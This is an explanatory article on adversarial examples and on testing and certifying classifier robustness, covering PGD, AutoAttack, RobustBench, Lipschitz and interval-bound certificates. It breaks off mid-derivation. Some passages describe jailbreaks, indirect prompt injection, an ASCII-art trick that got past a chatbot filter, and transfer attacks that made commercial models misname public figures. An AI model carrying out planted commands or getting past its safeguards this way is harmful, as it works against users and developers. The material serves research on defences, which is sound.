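# Theoretical robustness guarantees for adversarial defences and how they relate to robustness against unseen attacks

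## What are adversarial examples, and what counts as robustness?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, within stated limits, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The standard case is a photograph with a faint pattern added to its pixels. It looks the same to a person, but the model puts it in a different class. An adversarial defence is any change to a model, or to how people train or run it, that aims to keep its answers correct on such inputs. Some defences come with a mathematical proof that no small change to an input can alter the model's answer. For others, the evidence is a record of which attacks researchers tried and how often those attacks failed. Both kinds of evidence cover only attacks described in advance, and a real attacker may do something else.

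Most of the theory concerns classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as an image represented as a list of pixel values, computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. The margin is the gap between the highest score and the next highest. The scores depend on the model's weights, which are adjustable numbers and may run into the millions. A loss function turns the scores and the correct label into a single number, which is large when a wrong class scores well above the correct one. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, using the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. An attacker can also compute a gradient, but holds the weights fixed and varies the pixels instead. This gradient shows which pixels to brighten and which to darken to increase the loss.

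### Origins

People were fooling classifiers well before deep learning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, traces such attacks to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get a spam email past a linear filter and leave the message readable. Gradient-based attacks came later. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 paper posted online four years later, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) described one that worked on support vector machines (a classic type of classifier) and neural networks. In one demonstration, they capped the total change in grey level and altered a handwritten 3 until a linear classifier classified it as a 7. They also found that detectors of malicious PDF files were easy to evade.

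Christian Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the name "adversarial example", according to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026). The changes to an image can be tiny. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed how GoogLeNet, a large image network of the time, classified a photograph by moving each pixel value by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

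### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

Some changes to an input should change a model's answer, such as replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and is allowed to change.

The attacker may want any wrong answer or one particular wrong answer. Biggio and Roli list four things an attacker might know: the training data, the features that the model takes in, the learning algorithm and the trained weights. A white-box attacker sees the model's weights and gradients, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. A black-box attacker can still guess what kind of data the model was trained on, since a model that sorts animals presumably learned from pictures of animals. The attacker can then train a stand-in model on similar data, use its gradients to craft adversarial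 examples and try them on the real target. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), justifies assuming white-box access, which may seem unrealistically generous, as a test against the worst case. Its definition of white-box access also covers attackers who know which defence is in place.

What the attacker may change depends on the application. Biggio and colleagues assumed that removing content from a malicious PDF was infeasible, so their attacker could only add it. For images, researchers usually measure the change with a norm, and the threat model allows changes up to a perturbation budget, ε. For example, an image might have four pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). One attacker turns the image uniformly grey at 0.5. Another changes every pixel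 by 0.25, raising the first three and lowering the last.

| Change to the four pixels | ℓ∞: largest single change | ℓ2: Euclidean length | ℓ1: sum of absolute changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3, 0, 0, −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| +0.25, +0.25, +0.25, −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The two changes are equal in ℓ2 norm, but the greying is larger in ℓ∞ norm and smaller in ℓ1 norm. An ℓ∞ limit of ε = 0.3 would allow the second change but not the greying, so a robustness figure means little without both the norm and ε.

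### Attack and training as one problem

With a threat model in place, the search for an adversarial example becomes an optimisation problem. Write x for the input, y for its correct label, θ for the weights, L for the loss and δ for the change. The attacker looks for

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y),$$

that is, for the change within the budget that raises the loss the most. A high loss is a means here. The attack has succeeded if the predicted class is wrong, and the loss supplies a slope to climb on the way there.

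Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training procedure. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

D is the distribution that the data come from, E is the average over D, and S is the set of allowed changes. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training using the loss on the attacked inputs. In practice, the trainer attacks a batch of training images using the current weights, adjusts the weights on the altered images, and repeats. Mądry and colleagues point out that if this problem is fully solved and the worst-case loss is small, no allowed change fools the model, whatever method the attacker uses to search for one.

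But that requires the true inner maximum, which nobody can normally compute for a deep network. The loss has many separate peaks, and a method that climbs it stops at whichever peak it reaches. To find out how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly takes a step to increase the loss and then returns to the allowed region, from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The peaks it reached were far apart, but the loss was nearly the same at all of them, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. This is decent evidence about gradient search, though they accepted that isolated higher peaks might exist that such a search would miss.

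An attack can only find a loss at or below the true maximum. Adversarial training therefore minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, as Brau and colleagues note, and reducing that bound need not reduce the worst-case loss itself. The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* lists two alternatives to gradient search. Exact combinatorial optimisation finds the true maximum but takes too much computation for large networks. Convex relaxation solves an easier problem whose answer is guaranteed to be at or above the true maximum. This overestimate can be used to prove robustness, because if the correct class still scores highest under it, no allowed change to the input can alter the prediction.

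### Three accuracies

True robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose predicted class no change within ε can alter. At ε = 0 it equals ordinary accuracy. For larger ε it depends on the exact distance from each input to the nearest error. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) note in *LiST* that computing this distance is NP-hard, which in practice means that the running time of known exact methods rises steeply as networks grow. Researchers report two measures instead. Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the attacks that were run. Certified robust accuracy is the share that the model classifies correctly and that also have a certificate, which is a proof that no change within ε alters the prediction.

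Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly. An attack flips 30 of them, which leaves an empirical robust accuracy of 60%. A proof method then certifies 45 of the correctly classified images, so certified robust accuracy is 45%. The true figure must lie between the two:

certified robust accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy.

The left-hand inequality holds because an image with a valid proof is stable. The right-hand inequality holds because an image that no allowed change can flip will also survive the changes that an attack produces. The 15 images between 45 and 60 are undecided, since both the attack and the proof failed on them. A stronger attack might lower the 60, and a better proof technique might raise the 45, without any change to the model. The two figures bracket the true figure only if they refer to the same model, test images, norm and ε.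 An ℓ2 certificate and an ℓ∞ attack at the same nominal ε are not guaranteed to do so.

Some papers report attack success rate instead. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, count it over the images that the model classified correctly before the attack, which in the example gives 30 out of 90, or 33%. They also explain that a single adversarial example can refute a certificate but not a measured accuracy. It refutes the certificate if it lies inside the certified radius, the size of change up to which the proof is supposed to hold. A measured accuracy of 60% already allows for 40 failures in 100.

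A certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, but not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues observe that if a model is confidently wrong about an image, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Certified robust accuracy does not count such images as successes.

### A classifier whose distances are known exactly

For a linear classifier with two classes the three accuracies can coincide, because the distance to the decision boundary has a formula. Let the input be two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and let the score be

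g(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 3.5,

with class A where the score is positive and class B elsewhere. The boundary is the straight line where g is zero. At the point (1, 1) the score is 3.5, so the prediction is A. How far must an attacker move the point to change that?

- Under an ℓ∞ budget the attacker may lower both coordinates by ε, and the score falls by (3 + 4)ε = 7ε. It reaches zero at ε = 0.5. Lecture notes from MIT give the general rule: the largest possible shift is ε times the sum of the absolute weights.
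- Under an ℓ2 budget the best route is the perpendicular to the line, the solution that Purdue University's *Min-Distance Attacks* derives. The weights (3, 4) have Euclidean length 5, so the distance is 3.5 / 5 = 0.7, and the nearest boundary point is (0.58, 0.44).
- Under an ℓ1 budget it pays to spend everything on the coordinate with the larger weight. The score then falls by 4 per unit, and the distance is 3.5 / 4 = 0.875.

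For each of these distances, any smaller change provably leaves the prediction at A, and an attacker with even a slightly larger budget can flip it. Multiplying the whole formula by ten would raise the score at (1, 1) to 35 without moving the line or changing any of the three distances. A large score therefore doesn't indicate robustness unless one also knows how fast the score can change.

The example also shows the difference between being robust and being provably robust, which Brau and colleagues call logically independent properties. If the point moves to (0.5, 0.55), the score becomes 0.2 and the ℓ2 distance becomes 0.04. The proof is as exact as before, but it now shows that a tiny change is enough to alter the classification. Goodfellow and colleagues found the same thing on real data with logistic regression trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The model made errors on 1.6% of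 ordinary images. Under the worst ℓ∞ change with ε = 0.25, which is known exactly for this model, the error rate was 99%. The true robust accuracy was therefore 1%, even though linear classifiers like this one are among the easiest models to analyse.

Their explanation is that small changes add up. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the score can shift by εmn, while the ℓ∞ size of the change stays at ε for any n. In the two-number example, m is 3.5 and n is 2. With 784 pixels and weights of the same average size, an ε of about 0.0013 would be enough to reduce a score of 3.5 to zero.

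A model can also be robust but hard to certify. A large neural network could happen to learn the same straight line as its decision boundary. Its prediction at (1, 1) would be exactly as robust, out to an ℓ2 distance of 0.7, but an analyst who had only its weights would have no formula to apply and might prove stability only out to 0.1, or not at all. Ease of proof and distance from the boundary are thus independent properties of models, although a valid certificate for a given input and radius does imply robustness for that input and radius.

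### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Language models have weights, a loss and gradients too, and attackers can search for text that makes a forbidden answer likely, much as they search for changes to an image's pixels. The two most important kinds of attack are jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user works against the developer's rules, for instance by wording a request so that the model produces instructions it would otherwise refuse to give. In a prompt injection, a third party plants a command in a web page or document, and a model that reads it on a user's behalf carries the command out, often harming that user. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection, because they also use "prompt injection" for instructions that users type themselves. They attribute the weakness to instructions and data reaching the model through the same channel.

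The attacker's goal and knowledge carry over easily from images to text, but the allowed change does not. Text is discrete, a jailbreak need not resemble any harmless original, and no accepted norm measures whether two prompts mean the same thing. Vassilev and colleagues describe a forbidden word drawn as a picture out of keyboard characters, which got past a chatbot that blocked the same word in plain English. The two prompts mean the same thing even though their characters are very different.

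## Which attacks are defences tested against?

A robust accuracy figure is only as reliable as the attacks used to measure it. Attacks differ first in how much access to the model they need. The current NIST taxonomy (Vassilev and colleagues, March 2025) has a separate heading for attacks transferred from one model to another, alongside white-box and black-box attacks. Tests of image defences mostly assume white-box access and use gradients.

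### Gradient attacks

The simplest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. It takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1, so every pixel moves by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. For a linear classifier under an ℓ∞ limit, no other change raises the loss more. In a deep network, the gradient changes with the input, so a direction that raises the loss at first may lower it further along.

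PGD takes smaller steps and computes a new gradient after each one. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the general update, which for an ℓ∞ limit becomes

$$x^{(k+1)} = P\Big(x^{(k)} + \eta \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(k)}, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here η is the step size, and P is the projection, which moves a point outside the allowed region to the nearest point inside it. Under an ℓ∞ limit, P clips each pixel value to within ε of its original value.

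For example, suppose an image has two pixel values, (0.5, 0.5), and the budget is ε = 0.1, so each value must stay between 0.4 and 0.6. The loss is x₁ − 10(x₂ − 0.53)², which starts at 0.491, and the prediction changes once the loss passes 0.58. The gradient is (1, −20(x₂ − 0.53)), and the attacker uses a step size of 0.08.

- **Step 1.** The gradient at (0.5, 0.5) is (1, 0.6). Both entries are positive, so both values rise by 0.08. The new point, (0.58, 0.58), lies within the budget and has a loss of 0.555.
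- **Step 2.** The gradient is now (1, −1), so the first value rises and the second falls, which gives (0.66, 0.50). The projection cuts 0.66 back to 0.60. At (0.60, 0.50) the loss is 0.591, and the prediction changes.

FGSM would have gone straight to (0.6, 0.6), where the loss is only 0.551, so a test that relied on it would have counted this image as robust. PGD has also missed the true maximum, which is 0.600 at (0.60, 0.53). With a step of 0.08 it will never get there, because the second value alternates between 0.50 and 0.58.

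The choice of attack matters just as much on real models. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports a defended classifier with an accuracy of 86.1% on unaltered images, 62.3% under FGSM and 49.1% under AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks. The gap can be wider if the defender also trains on a one-step attack. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) trained a network that classified 90.4% of images correctly under the one-step attack used in training. It got none right under a stronger set of attacks, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting.

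### Searching by distance, by query and by proxy

PGD fixes the budget and raises the loss. A minimum-distance attack looks instead for the smallest change that alters the prediction. The best-known example, which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published in 2017, minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i,\; 0\Big),$$

where z_y is the score of the correct class for the altered image and the other z_i are the scores of the wrong classes. The second term is positive while the correct class still leads and zero once it has lost. If the constant c is too small, the prediction stays as it was, and if c is too large, the change is bigger than it needs to be. The attacker therefore tries several values and keeps the smallest change that works. This yields a distance for each image, from which one can read off an empirical robust accuracy at any ε by counting the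 correctly classified images whose distance is larger.

Some attacks need no gradients. The Square Attack picks a square region of the image at random, shifts its colours to the edge of the budget and submits the result to the model. It keeps the change if the scores move towards a wrong class, then tries another square. Because it uses only the scores, it can succeed on a model whose gradients mislead PGD. Other attacks use only the predicted class, which makes the search harder. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) observes that RayS, a strong label-only attack, tends to give higher robust accuracies than the defences' original papers report, so it is a poor test by itself.

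An attacker who cannot query the target freely can attack a substitute and hope that the result transfers. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) did this with ordinary PGD in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*. They used public image encoders, which turn a picture into a list of numbers representing its content, and altered photographs until their numbers resembled those for a different picture. They then showed the photographs to commercial models whose weights they had never seen. Four of these models, when asked to name the public figure in a photograph, failed to give the right name in 84% to 96% of cases. Getting a model to give one particular wrong name worked less often, in 22% to 54% of cases.

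### AutoAttack

By 2020, many papers had reported defences as robust because the PGD attack they used was badly tuned. Croce and Hein attributed this partly to PGD's fixed step size, which can make the attack repeatedly overshoot a peak, as in the example above. The other cause they identified is cross-entropy, the usual training loss. When the correct class scores far above the rest, this loss and its gradient become so small that the computer rounds them to zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a model's scores by a large constant has this effect without changing any prediction. On one published CIFAR-10 defence, Croce and Hein found that almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD had little effect. Dividing the scores by a constant made the same attack work. This is a case of gradient masking, in which a defence's gradients fail to lead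 attacks to adversarial examples that still exist.

Their remedy for the step size is Auto-PGD. It starts with large steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if progress has stalled, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far. In the two-pixel example, halving the step to 0.04 and restarting from (0.60, 0.50) leads to (0.60, 0.54), where the loss is 0.599.

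For the scaling problem they proposed a loss called the difference of logits ratio (DLR). For an image that the model still classifies correctly, it is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎ and z₍₃₎ are the three highest scores in order. With scores of 10, 7 and 4, the DLR loss is −3/6 = −0.5. With scores of 10,000, 7,000 and 4,000 it is still −0.5, whereas the cross-entropy loss has dropped from about 0.05 to a number too small for the computer to store.

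AutoAttack combines two versions of Auto-PGD with two older attacks, and leaves the user no settings to choose.

| Component | Access | Method | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | White-box | Raises the usual training loss | 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD on targeted DLR | White-box | Pushes towards one chosen wrong class at a time | 100 steps for each of 9 classes |
| FAB | White-box | Looks for the smallest change that reaches a chosen wrong class | 100 steps for each of 9 classes |
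| Square Attack | Black-box | Random search using the model's scores | 5,000 queries |

Each component runs only on the images that survived the ones before it, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail on it. Averaging accuracy over attacks would overstate robustness. If two attacks each fool the model on a different 20 of 100 images, the average accuracy is 80%, but an attacker who can use both brings it down to 60%.

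Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. It runs the same four attacks against every defence, so it can't replace an attack designed for a particular one.

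Researchers still use AutoAttack, though not always in full. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB as too weak to matter and tests on a quarter of the images, with results about half a point above the official ones. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) applies all four attacks and reports that FAB and Square found nothing that the two Auto-PGD attacks had missed. One would expect this of models without gradient masking. Square is included because some models do have gradient masking, and researchers can't tell in advance which ones.

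### Standard budgets and the RobustBench leaderboard

A few budgets have become customary for three collections of labelled images. CIFAR-10 contains colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, CIFAR-100 contains similar pictures in a hundred classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in a thousand classes. Croce and colleagues adopted these budgets for RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted the models on RobustBench's four main lists.

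| Images | Norm and budget | Models listed, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 |

The two CIFAR-10 budgets allow quite different changes. Under the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, an attacker can move every colour value by up to eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and moving all of them by 8/255 gives a change with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Under the ℓ2 budget, an attacker can move a single value by 0.5, about sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit. Robustness within one budget therefore doesn't imply robustness within the other.

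For each model, RobustBench lists its accuracy on unaltered images, its robust accuracy under AutoAttack, its architecture, its source paper and any extra training data. It also lists the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure any attack has produced, and flags AutoAttack results that may be unreliable. The organisers run AutoAttack themselves and invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks.

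They also refuse some kinds of defence. A model must generally have non-zero gradients, must give the same output each time for the same input, and must not solve an optimisation problem while it classifies. Croce and colleagues explain that defences which break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust, and that no standard test works reliably on them. The leaderboard therefore covers only defences that AutoAttack can measure, which excludes randomised ones in particular.

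By mid-2026, the newest of the leaderboard's 186 models dated from 2024. Sources disagree on which CIFAR-10 model leads under the ℓ∞ limit. Bunzel, using AutoAttack results, ranks MeanSparse first with 75.28%. The tables that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues distribute with the *RobustBench* software list the same model at 73.10%, just behind another at 73.71%. The lower figure fits their policy of reporting the best known accuracy, and it suggests that AutoAttack overstated MeanSparse's robustness by about two points.

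### Changes that no small ℓp budget describes

Sparse attacks may change each pixel a lot, but they limit how many pixels they change. Researchers write this as an ℓ0 limit, although ℓ0 isn't a true norm. The limit makes the search harder for gradient methods. Suppose the limit is 20 pixels, and two changes each alter a different set of 20. Their average alters 40 and breaks the limit, so a search can't move smoothly between allowed changes. Zhong and colleagues note that applying PGD naively works poorly here, and they test with Sparse-AutoAttack, a set of white-box and black-box attacks built for this limit.

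A patch attack also leaves most of the image unchanged, but the altered pixels form one block, such as a sticker, and may take any colour. Rotations and shifts move the whole image. If an image consists of vertical black and white stripes one pixel wide, shifting it sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. This is the largest ℓ∞ change possible, yet a person would see the same stripes. An angle and two distances are enough to describe a rotation and shift, so an attacker can simply try many combinations. Colour attacks change an image's hues but keep its shapes.

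Physical attacks alter an object before it is photographed. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) lists eyeglasses and T-shirts that fool face recognition, and patches that make a vehicle's classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. The attacker doesn't control the distance, angle or lighting, so the pattern must work across a range of conditions. Attackers usually optimise its average effect over many simulated views.

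Language models face four main types of attack: fixed sets of harmful or misleading prompts; gradient search over tokens, the word fragments that a model reads; automated search or reinforcement learning, in which another model writes and improves the attacks; and human testers. None of these has an agreed ε, because the size of an edit doesn't show how much it changes the text's meaning. A second model could check whether two texts mean the same thing, but Mangal and colleagues point out that an attacker might fool the checker along with the target, which would make any proof that relied on the checker unsound. Testers can still limit the length of added text or the number of attempts, but these limits measure only the attacker's effort.

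### Do real attackers make small changes?

Critics have long doubted that small ℓp changes resemble real attacks. As Mangal and colleagues summarise the objection, the threat model is both too weak and too strong. A real attacker has no reason to stay within 8/255 if a sticker or a different photograph would work, so the model is too weak. It is also too strong because it assumes the attacker can set every pixel exactly, which someone standing beside a road sign can't do.

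Mangal and colleagues reply that ℓp robustness is a minimal requirement. A model that reacts to a meaningless change too small for people to notice is relying on features unrelated to the object, and this is a defect whether or not anyone exploits it. They add that methods developed for ℓp limits carry over to some other changes. For rotations, which don't keep pixel changes small, one can limit the angle instead and apply similar techniques. Croce and colleagues likewise call robustness to small ℓp changes necessary but not sufficient.

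This seems right about the quality of a model, but whether it holds for security depends on the attacker's access. The maker of a road-sign classifier mainly has to worry about stickers and paint, and robustness to tiny digital changes may do little against those. That robustness matters more for a service that accepts image files from strangers, because its attackers can set every pixel.

For years even that case seemed purely academic, since attackers seldom gained anything by hiding their changes from people. Zhang and colleagues argue that this has changed because people now ask AI models about images they are looking at themselves. If the image looks ordinary, the user has no sign that the model has answered about something else. Most of their attacks used an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the same as the CIFAR-10 benchmark, which is good evidence that changes of this size matter in practice. But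 8/255 was too little when an image contained prominent text, such as the name on a box of medicine, so they raised the budget to 32/255. They also concede that attentive users may notice some of their changes, even at 4/255 or 8/255. An attacker who only needs to fool some users can accept that risk, so a defence that holds up to 8/255 may still face larger changes.

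## How can a network be proved robust around an input?

When an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. They ran PGD against a small network for 200 steps from ten random starting points on a picture of a handwritten 8, and the network still classified the worst image they found as an 8. An exhaustive search within the same perturbation budget then found an image that the network classified as a 2. A proof has to cover every allowed image at once, and the proofs that need the least computation do so with a single upper bound on how fast the network's scores can change.

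### Lipschitz certificates

The Lipschitz constant L of a function is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. Let F(x) be the list of class scores, and measure both changes in ℓ2 norm. Then for every input x and change δ,

$$\|F(x+\delta)-F(x)\|_2 \le L\,\|\delta\|_2 .$$

Suppose the top score leads the runner-up by a margin M. To change the prediction, an attacker has to close this gap. The shortest way is to lower the top score by M/2 and raise the runner-up by M/2, which changes the list of scores by a Euclidean length of

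$$\sqrt{(M/2)^2+(M/2)^2} = M/\sqrt{2}.$$

Moving only one of the two scores would take a length of M. Since a change δ moves the scores by at most L‖δ‖₂, the attacker needs a δ at least as long as

$$r = \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L},$$

and no shorter change can alter the prediction. This r is the certified radius. With a margin of 0.3 and L = 1, it is 0.3/1.414 = 0.212. In steps of an 8-bit image file that is about 54/255. The customary ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, so this image would not count as certified there. It would need a margin of about 0.71.

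The same argument works in other norms if L is measured in the same norm. The general formula in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) gives a divisor of 2 for ℓ∞ and 1 for ℓ1, in place of √2. The certificate takes almost no extra computation, because the network has to compute the scores anyway. Massena and colleagues used it on networks that label every pixel of a street scene, and obtained certificates for images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels in less than 0.1 seconds. They also point out that such certificates are pessimistic, because the formula allows for any movement of the scores up to length L‖δ‖₂, including movements that no change to the image can produce.

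### Why an ordinary network gets a poor bound

The hard part is finding L. A network is a chain of layers, and its constant is at most the product of the layers' constants. In the ℓ2 norm, the constant of a linear layer is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which the weight matrix stretches any vector. ReLU, the most common activation function, replaces negative values with zero and has a constant of 1. Multiplying the layers' spectral norms therefore gives a valid L, but for an ordinary network it is usually far too large.

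For example, suppose one layer multiplies one coordinate by 10 and the other by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the product is 100. But together the two layers return every input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. With a margin of 0.3, we can prove a radius of only 0.002 using the product, compared with 0.212 using the true constant. The product is exact only if the direction each layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. The errors also multiply across layers, so if each of 20 layers adds a factor of 1.5, the final constant is more than 3,000 times too large.

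Even with the exact constant, some networks would get only a small certified radius, because their outputs do change very quickly. Brau and colleagues found that the margin of a ResNet-56, an ordinary image network, fell from 10.2 to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07 from one CIFAR-10 picture. A network built to have a constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same picture.

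### Networks built from 1-Lipschitz layers

If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, and the formula can use L = 1 without estimating it. However, the bound becomes loose if the layers shrink distances too much. Twenty layers that each halve distances together have a true constant of about one millionth. The margin shrinks accordingly, but the formula still divides it by √2 · 1. Designers therefore prefer orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length.

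Brau and colleagues group the methods for producing orthogonal weight matrices by where the constraint is imposed. Adding a penalty to the training loss is simple, but it only brings the weights close to orthogonal. A formula can turn any unconstrained matrix into an orthogonal one, but it must be computed throughout training. The training algorithm can also be designed so that each update moves from one orthogonal matrix to another.

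The current example of that last approach is *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). An ordinary gradient step would leave the weight matrix no longer orthogonal, so LipNeXt multiplies it by another orthogonal matrix instead. This second matrix is the exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix, one that equals minus its own transpose. Exact matrix exponentials are slow to compute, but the steps in training a large network are small, so the first few terms of the series are nearly accurate enough. An exact correction once per pass through the data removes the accumulated error.

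A LipNeXt block treats the image as a grid with a list of values, called channels, at each position. It works as follows:

1. Add a learned number to each position, so that later layers can tell positions apart.
2. Multiply the channels by an orthogonal matrix R.
3. Shift some channels by one position up, down, left or right, wrapping around at the edges.
4. Multiply by the transpose of R, then by another orthogonal matrix, and add a constant.
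5. Replace a fixed fraction of the channels by their absolute values.

In exact arithmetic, none of these steps can increase the distance between two inputs. The shifts replace convolutions, the small sliding filters that image networks usually use to combine neighbouring pixels. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wraparound edges preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter just shifts the image and perhaps flips its sign, so using shifts directly loses little. The absolute value replaces ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and so tends to shrink the signal.

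Because all this takes little compute, they could train networks with one to two billion weights, while most earlier systems of this kind had at most 32 million. Certified accuracy on ImageNet was still rising at the largest size. This is strong evidence against the old complaint that Lipschitz methods don't scale, though only for ℓ2 changes.

The training loss matters as much as the architecture. A 1-Lipschitz network with a margin of 0.001 gives a correct certificate, but the certified radius is too small to be useful, so the usual losses penalise any image whose margin is below √2·L·ε. Attention, the operation at the core of language models, is a harder obstacle. It multiplies parts of the input by one another and has no finite Lipschitz constant over unrestricted inputs. Researchers have built variants that do have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer (a network based on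 attention) certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Passing a box through the network

An ℓ2 certificate is poorly suited to ℓ∞ attacks. To cover every change of up to 8/255 per colour value in a CIFAR-10 picture, its radius would have to be at least 1.74. For ℓ∞ limits, it makes more sense to start from the set of allowed inputs, a box with a lower and an upper limit for each colour value. Interval bound propagation (IBP) starts from this box and computes, layer by layer, a box that contains every value the layer can produce.

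For a linear layer with weights W and constants b, Gowal and colleagues describe the incoming box by its centre μ and its radius r, the distance from the centre to each side. The outgoing box has

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights, as in the ℓ∞ rule for linear classifiers. For a ReLU, one applies the function to both ends of the interval, so that [l, u] becomes [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

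An example network has two inputs and two hidden neurons. It predicts class A if m, class A's score minus class B's score, is positive. The input is (0.5, 0.4) and ε is 0.1.

| Quantity | Centre | Radius | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| x₂ | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| a₁ = x₁ + x₂ | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 to 1.1 |
| a₂ = x₁ − x₂ | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.3 |
| h₁ = ReLU(a₁) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 to 1.1 |
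| h₂ = ReLU(a₂) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 to 0.3 |
| m = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.35 | −0.1 to 0.6 |

At the input, m is 0.3, so the prediction is A. IBP gives m a lower bound of −0.1, so it cannot certify the prediction. The prediction is still robust, because the smallest value m can actually take is 0.1, at the point (0.4, 0.3).

The overestimate comes from the last row. To reach −0.1, h₁ would have to be 0.7 while h₂ is 0.3. But h₁ is 0.7 only when x₁ is 0.4, whereas h₂ is 0.3 only when x₁ is 0.6. IBP keeps a separate range for each neuron and ignores that both depend on the same inputs. In a deep network this happens at every layer, and the boxes can grow until they are useless. But IBP needs only about as much computation as running the network twice.

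### Linear bounds

One can keep some of these dependencies by bounding each neuron with linear functions of the input, instead of with two constants. Linear layers then need no approximation at all. Neither does a ReLU whose input is positive throughout the box, or negative throughout. The trouble comes from unstable ReLUs, whose input a can have either sign, with l < 0 < u. The tightest convex region around such a ReLU is a triangle. The lines 0 and a bound it from below, and the line through the two end points bounds it from above:

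$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a) \le \frac{u\,(a-l)}{u-l}.$$

In the example only h₂ is unstable. Its limits are −0.1 and 0.3, so h₂ ≤ 0.75(a₂ + 0.1). Substituting this into m gives

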